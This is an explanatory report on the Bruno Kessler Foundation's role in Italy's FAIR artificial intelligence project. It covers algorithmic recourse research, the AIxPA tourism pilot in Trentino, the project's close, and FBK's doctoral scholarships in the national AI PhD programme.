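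The researchers simulated the applicants who answered these questions. They drew the applicants' preferences from the same type of statistical distribution that PEAR assumes, which made the test about as favourable to the method as possible. They acknowledged that the field still lacked trials with real users, and explained that it is hard to recreate the situation of someone who feels unfairly treated.

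*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) describes a small pilot that tested a related system with people. Twelve participants, recruited through university students, played loan applicants. Each used one interface that guided them by asking about their preferences and another that let them change any feature. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference, though some participants commented that the free version was more exciting and the guided one quicker. The researchers also reported correlations between time spent and satisfaction, but 12 people are too few to support them, and one printed value is 2.6, which is impossible for a correlation.

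The most important result in this line is negative. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows that advice can fail because the world changes while people follow it. For example, a bank requires a score of 100 and an applicant has 90. She learns that a degree would add 10 points and spends four years getting one. If economic conditions take a point a year off her score, she finishes at 96 and the bank refuses her again. Advice with a safety margin of 3 points would have left her at 99, still too low. The researchers proved that any fixed margin fails under some trend and delay. New advice at graduation does not solve the problem, because it would also take time to follow.

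They also proved that nobody can work out the best plan for a particular person in advance unless chance plays no part in her future. Their algorithm instead simulates many possible futures for the applicant and searches for a low-effort plan that works even in the worst of them. In simulations, the older methods failed more often as trends grew stronger, and planning for the future made the advice more durable. But the algorithm needs a good forecast of how the world will change, which a bank may not have. The two methods are still separate. PEAR does not account for changes over time, and the tests of the time-aware algorithm measured effort in the same way for everybody.

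Bruno Lepri presented the work on recourse and preferences again at FAIR's general conference in December 2025. He also spoke about AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people. Such an agent also needs information about its user's preferences, and Lepri asked how to make sure it stays loyal to the user.

### AIxPA, a test in Trentino's public administration

AIxPA was the spoke's main example of research reaching the public. According to FBK Magazine, it began when the Autonomous Province of Trento asked whether AI could help build better services for citizens. FBK used expertise from FAIR to try to make tourism more sustainable for visitors and residents. Paolo Traverso explained Integrative AI using the combination of the tourist-flow forecast and the what-if tool, with its example of extra parking. The intended users include local tourism operators, who get recommendations on improving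 their accommodation.

The design resembles algorithmic recourse, since a learned model predicts an outcome and a second tool looks for an action that would improve it. It probably has the same weakness of relying on a forecast that may not hold long enough, because a car park takes years to plan and build.

FBK Magazine reported that the results were available to public administrations across Italy. It gave no figures for the accuracy of the forecasts, the number of operators who used the tool, or any change in traffic, parking or visitor numbers. Without these figures, readers cannot judge whether the recommendations were better than those of an experienced local official.

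Traverso complained at the December conference that "Italy is full of pilot projects" and offered AIxPA as an example of the systemic approach the country needs. But he described AIxPA as a project that FBK had tested in Trento and could extend nationwide, and a successful pilot would fit the same description. He may have been referring to how the work was organised, with public offices identifying a need, researchers developing a solution and companies turning it into a product. That model is reasonable, and the province's opening question fits the first step. A better test of whether AIxPA is more than a pilot is whether administrations elsewhere adopt the tool and keep paying for it, and the magazine named none that had.

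Traverso's other example, work with the civil protection service, has a more obvious use. FBK's researchers used remote sensing to assess damage from fires, earthquakes and floods, including in places where nobody had yet reported damage. He acknowledged that such systems were less sensational than other AI.

### The Rome conference and the end of the project

FAIR's general conference took place in Rome from 10 to 12 December 2025. Researchers and companies reviewed the finished work and discussed what should follow the PNRR. Bernardo Magnini represented FBK in the session on language models, which dealt largely with evaluating them in Italian and with Minerva, a large language model trained on Italian from the start. FBK Magazine reported that FAIR had 350 researchers. The partners had given the same number in 2022, before they recruited anyone, so it does not show how many of the 150 planned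 hires they made.

The project was originally due to end three weeks later, on 31 December. A page from one of FBK's research units lists it as closed, with an end date of 30 April 2026. The page gives no reason for the four extra months and does not show whether they applied to the whole partnership.

The FAIR foundation in Pisa was meant to continue after the grant ended. In December 2025 FBK Magazine described it as continuing its role as a national infrastructure for AI, but named no new funder or budget. As of July 2026, the magazine's list of stories about the foundation at FBK had nothing newer. This is weak evidence that the foundation had little new activity, because it could have won money or started projects that the magazine did not cover.

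FBK's own researchers were in a safer position because FAIR had never been their only source of funding. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme also funded the translation study and FAMA through Meetween, a project on virtual meetings, and the recourse research through two other projects, TANGO and ELIAS. This makes it harder to tell how much of each result Italy's grant paid for.

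## FBK and the national PhD programme in AI, 2021 to 2026

FAIR's partners planned to recruit 100 doctoral students, and in their 2022 proposal to MUR they promised to "leverage and expand" PhD-AI.it, Italy's national PhD programme in AI. FBK had funded scholarships in the programme since its first intake in 2021. The programme's calls for applicants list 12 FBK scholarships up to 2026. These scholarships are a small part of FBK's doctoral training, and FAIR probably paid for none of them.

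### Five courses and a joint diploma

CNR and the University of Pisa coordinate PhD-AI.it, a federation of five three-year courses. All five teach the foundations of AI, and each specialises in one area of application: society (led by Pisa), health (Campus Bio-Medico), agrifood and the environment (Naples Federico II), security (Sapienza), and industry (Politecnico di Torino). More than 60 universities and research institutions take part. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence PhD Programme* (2025) still listed the programme as active in December 2025.

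The five lead universities and CNR all joined FAIR. They are presumably the six PhD-AI.it founders mentioned in the FAIR proposal, so the partnership was promising to expand a programme its members already ran.

Universities, research bodies, companies and the ministry each pay for particular scholarships. Sapienza's *Concorso per l'ammissione al Corso di dottorato di ricerca nazionale* (2021), the first call for the security course, sets out the rules. A scholarship can come with a fixed topic and place of work. Applicants may state preferences, but a committee allocates the scholarships in order of ranking. If no one receives a fixed-topic scholarship, the course has one place fewer. The lead university issues the final diploma jointly with the other four, and the diploma also carries the logos of the participating institutions, which included FBK in the security course.

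That is as close as FBK comes to awarding a doctorate, because only a university can confer the degree. FBK's *Linee Guida* (2025), a guide for its staff, describes how FBK sets up a scholarship with any university:

1. An FBK researcher proposes a topic and identifies the budget that will pay for it.
2. FBK signs an agreement with the university.
3. The university publishes the call and selects the student. An FBK researcher may sit on the committee if the university appoints them.
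4. The student enrols at the university, and FBK provides supervision and research facilities.

If nobody takes the scholarship, FBK can ask the university to advertise it again.

### FBK's scholarships in the security course

The table lists the scholarships FBK offered, alone or with a partner. It leaves out places reserved for people who already have a job.

| Intake | Course | FBK scholarships | All scholarships in the course |
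|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | Security | 3 | 28 |
| 2022/23 | Security | 3 | 33 |
| 2023/24 | Security | 1 | 43 |
| 2025/26 | Society | 2 (both with Bologna) | 46 |
| 2026/27 | Society | 3 (two with Bologna) | 36 |

FBK's first three topics were a formal approach to trustworthy autonomy, automated assistants for confidential computing (which protects data during processing), and machine-learning models small enough to process sound on connected devices. The first is close to the verification research that Cimatti and Sebastiani led in FAIR, but FBK advertised the topic a year and a half before FAIR began.

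FBK again offered three scholarships in the 2022 edition of Sapienza's call, but Sapienza's ranking list, *Dottorato Nazionale in Intelligenza Artificiale*, shows a winner for only one of them. That scholarship's topic combined AI with process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from its computer records. Ten of the 37 people on the main list had withdrawn. Applicants had taken 18 of the 26 places in the category that included FBK's, and all nine places in the other two categories filled from the list. FBK may have filled its other two scholarships later.

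The stipend that year was 16,243 euros before the student's social security contributions, or about 48,700 over three years. Three scholarships would therefore have cost FBK about 146,000 euros in stipends alone.

There is little evidence that FBK took part in the other courses before 2025. It is not listed among the partners of the society course in 2021, when Data Science PhD's *In Evidence* advertised 44 positions, or in 2023, when the University of Pisa offered 52 grants. It is also not among the affiliates listed in the University of Naples Federico II's *Doctoral Course of National Interest Artificial Intelligence for Agrifood and the Environment*, which offered 32 scholarships for 2024/25.

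FBK's *Calls Archive* gives some indirect evidence about the other courses. Its list of universities includes neither Campus Bio-Medico nor Naples Federico II, so FBK probably funded nobody in the health or agrifood courses. FBK's part in the industry course is uncertain. The list includes Politecnico di Torino, but FBK also works with that university outside the national programme, for example on a chemical engineering doctorate in 2023. The archive is also incomplete, with no entry for the 2025 intake.

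The other gap is the 2024/25 intake, for which no FBK scholarship has been found in any of the five courses. However, Sapienza's *National PhD in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the security course, gives totals without naming the funders.

### The University of Trento's separate scholarships

The University of Trento, FBK's partner in Spoke 2, took part in the national programme independently of FBK, co-financing nine scholarships in the society course, three in 2021 and two in each of the next three years. Eight of the nine had a supervisor who also led a Spoke 2 work package: Andrea Passerini, Nicu Sebe, Elisa Ricci or Marco Roveri. Passerini's topics included explanations that take account of the limits of human thinking, and ways for people and machines to make decisions together.

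These scholarships, which were the university's, brought the national programme closer to Integrative AI than most of FBK's did. The university is not among the funders listed in the 2025 and 2026 calls. FBK first appears in that list in 2025, so it replaced the university as Trento's funder of the society course, though nothing suggests that the two planned this.

### Whether FAIR paid for any FBK scholarship

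The first six can't have depended on FAIR, because Sapienza advertised the second three in July 2022 and MUR did not award FAIR's grant until October.

The 2023 scholarship is the most likely candidate for FAIR funding, because FAIR was then under way and hiring. Sapienza's *Call for admission to the PhD of National interest in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) groups the 43 scholarships by funding source. The group funded by extended partnerships such as FAIR has seven scholarships, all financed by Sapienza, with a project code for Spoke 5, the branch of FAIR that Sapienza led. FBK's scholarship, based in Trento, is instead in the group funded by university departments and third parties.

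FBK's scholarships in the University of Trento's own doctorate support the same conclusion. The university's *Reserved topic scholarships* (2023) describes 19 of them in its spring call, and none of the descriptions mentions FAIR.

The absence is significant because FBK did name the Italian Space Agency project that funded another of the 19, on radar data from planetary missions. FBK's current guide also requires a call to state when project money pays for a scholarship.

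The one scholarship on the same page with a FAIR label belongs to the University of Trento. It funds research on using cameras and radio signals to understand how people behave indoors, and the contact is the university's Fausto Giunchiglia. The university belonged to FAIR only through Spoke 2, so the spoke's money probably paid for at least one doctorate, though outside the national programme.

FAIR probably didn't fund the later scholarships either. A student who started in November 2025 would finish in October 2028, two and a half years after FAIR closed. FBK could still have used FAIR money without labelling it, but no document suggests that it did.

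FAIR helped expand the national programme elsewhere. Sapienza's course grew from 33 scholarships in 2022 to 43 in 2023, and FAIR paid for seven of the 43. Two other PNRR schemes, both for doctorates, paid for 29, up from five the year before under an earlier scheme. Most of the new money therefore came directly from the recovery plan and would have been available without FAIR. The University of Pisa also named FAIR as a co-funder of its course in 2023, but did not say how many scholarships FAIR funded. The seven at Sapienza and one at Trento make eight known FAIR scholarships that year. This is far below the planned 100, but it leaves out Pisa's and any that the other spokes funded, so it does not show that FAIR missed its target.

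### From security to the AI Act

FBK's topics changed when it moved to the society course. In the 2025 call (University of Pisa, *Apply*), FBK and the University of Bologna jointly financed two of the 46 scholarships, and the students were to work in both Bologna and Trento. Both topics concern compliance, or making sure that an AI system meets its legal requirements.

Sara Tonelli of FBK and Michele Lombardi of Bologna were to supervise the first, on fairness and robustness in language models. The topic follows naturally from FBK's research on gender bias in translation, since enforcing a fairness rule requires a way to measure unfairness.

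The second applies the same two tests, fairness and robustness, to digital twins, with Roberta Calegari of Bologna and Marco Pistore of FBK as supervisors. A digital twin is a computer model of a real thing, such as a city's traffic, that operators update with data from the original and use to try out changes. A twin built from mobile phone data may undercount older people who leave their phones at home, and it would be unfair to them if the city used it to plan bus timetables. A twin that predicted an empty motorway at rush hour because of one broken sensor would not be robust.

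Students on the course received about 1,200 euros a month after deductions, and a research budget of about 11,000 euros over three years.

For 2026/27, the University of Pisa's *PhD Programme in Artificial Intelligence* lists 37 positions, 36 with ordinary scholarships and one for someone who already has a job. FBK and Bologna again offered two positions. One is on fair and compliant AI in "civic digital twins", which model a city or community, and the other on robust and compliant AI for studying environmental pollution. Civic digital twins are similar to the what-if tool that FBK built for tourism in Trentino.

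FBK was the sole funder of a third scholarship, on applying the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in public bodies and companies. It was one of two scholarships in the course's subject area on regulation and governance. The University of Naples "L'Orientale" funded the other, on the legal analysis of digital assistants for consumers.

All five topics therefore deal with whether AI systems meet rules that people have set. FAIR had assigned this problem to its transversal project on trustworthy AI, to which only one of Spoke 2's work packages was formally linked. FBK has given the problem more attention in these scholarships than it received in the spoke's plan. The titles do not show how much the students will use the spoke's methods, and the first theses are not due until late 2028.

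### A small part of FBK's doctoral training

Most of FBK's doctoral students come through routes other than PhD-AI.it, the national programme in AI. FBK has run its International PhD Program since 2016, according to its *About FBK PhD Program*. The students enrol at partner universities in Italy and abroad but do their research at FBK, under its researchers. The program covers all doctoral students based at FBK, so it presumably includes those from PhD-AI.it.

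The University of Trento is the main partner for which figures exist. In 2025 its doctorate in information engineering and computer science offered 39 scholarships, 17 of them reserved for FBK topics (*Call for application*, 2025). FBK had two scholarships in the national programme that year, both shared with Bologna. The national programme therefore supplied at most about a tenth of FBK's new scholarships in 2025.

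The gap was wider in 2023, when FBK funded 19 of the 36 scholarships in the University of Trento's *Call for applications to IECS Doctoral School now open* (2023) and one in the national programme. The year before, according to FBK's *Call for PhD Programme in Information Engineering and Computer Science* (2022), FBK had 12 of the 30 positions at Trento and three in the national programme, at least one of which was filled.

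The Trento scholarships are also closer to the research programme of Spoke 2. One from 2023, "Integrative Machine Translation", was for research on giving neural translation models symbolic information about the context of a request and making them follow a user's choice of gender or formality. Another was for research on using machine learning to adapt a general-purpose planner to a particular job. In 2025 the topics included SMT-based software checking and "certifying model checking", which matches the spoke's aim of producing proofs that others can verify. A student who wanted to work on Integrative AI at FBK had many more openings through Trento than through PhD-AI.it.

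The university is in the same city as FBK and the two institutions already had a joint AI project, which probably explains much of this. Their agreement also suits FBK, which owns the intellectual property in results that students produce on its scholarships. When university staff contribute, the two institutions negotiate shares separately.

The University of Udine, like Trento, offers an alternative to the national programme. For the 2026 intake, FBK agreed to fund five scholarships in Udine's doctorate in computer science and AI, two more than it offered through PhD-AI.it. Their topics include the verification of safety-critical systems and automated planning, both of which FBK had also worked on in FAIR.
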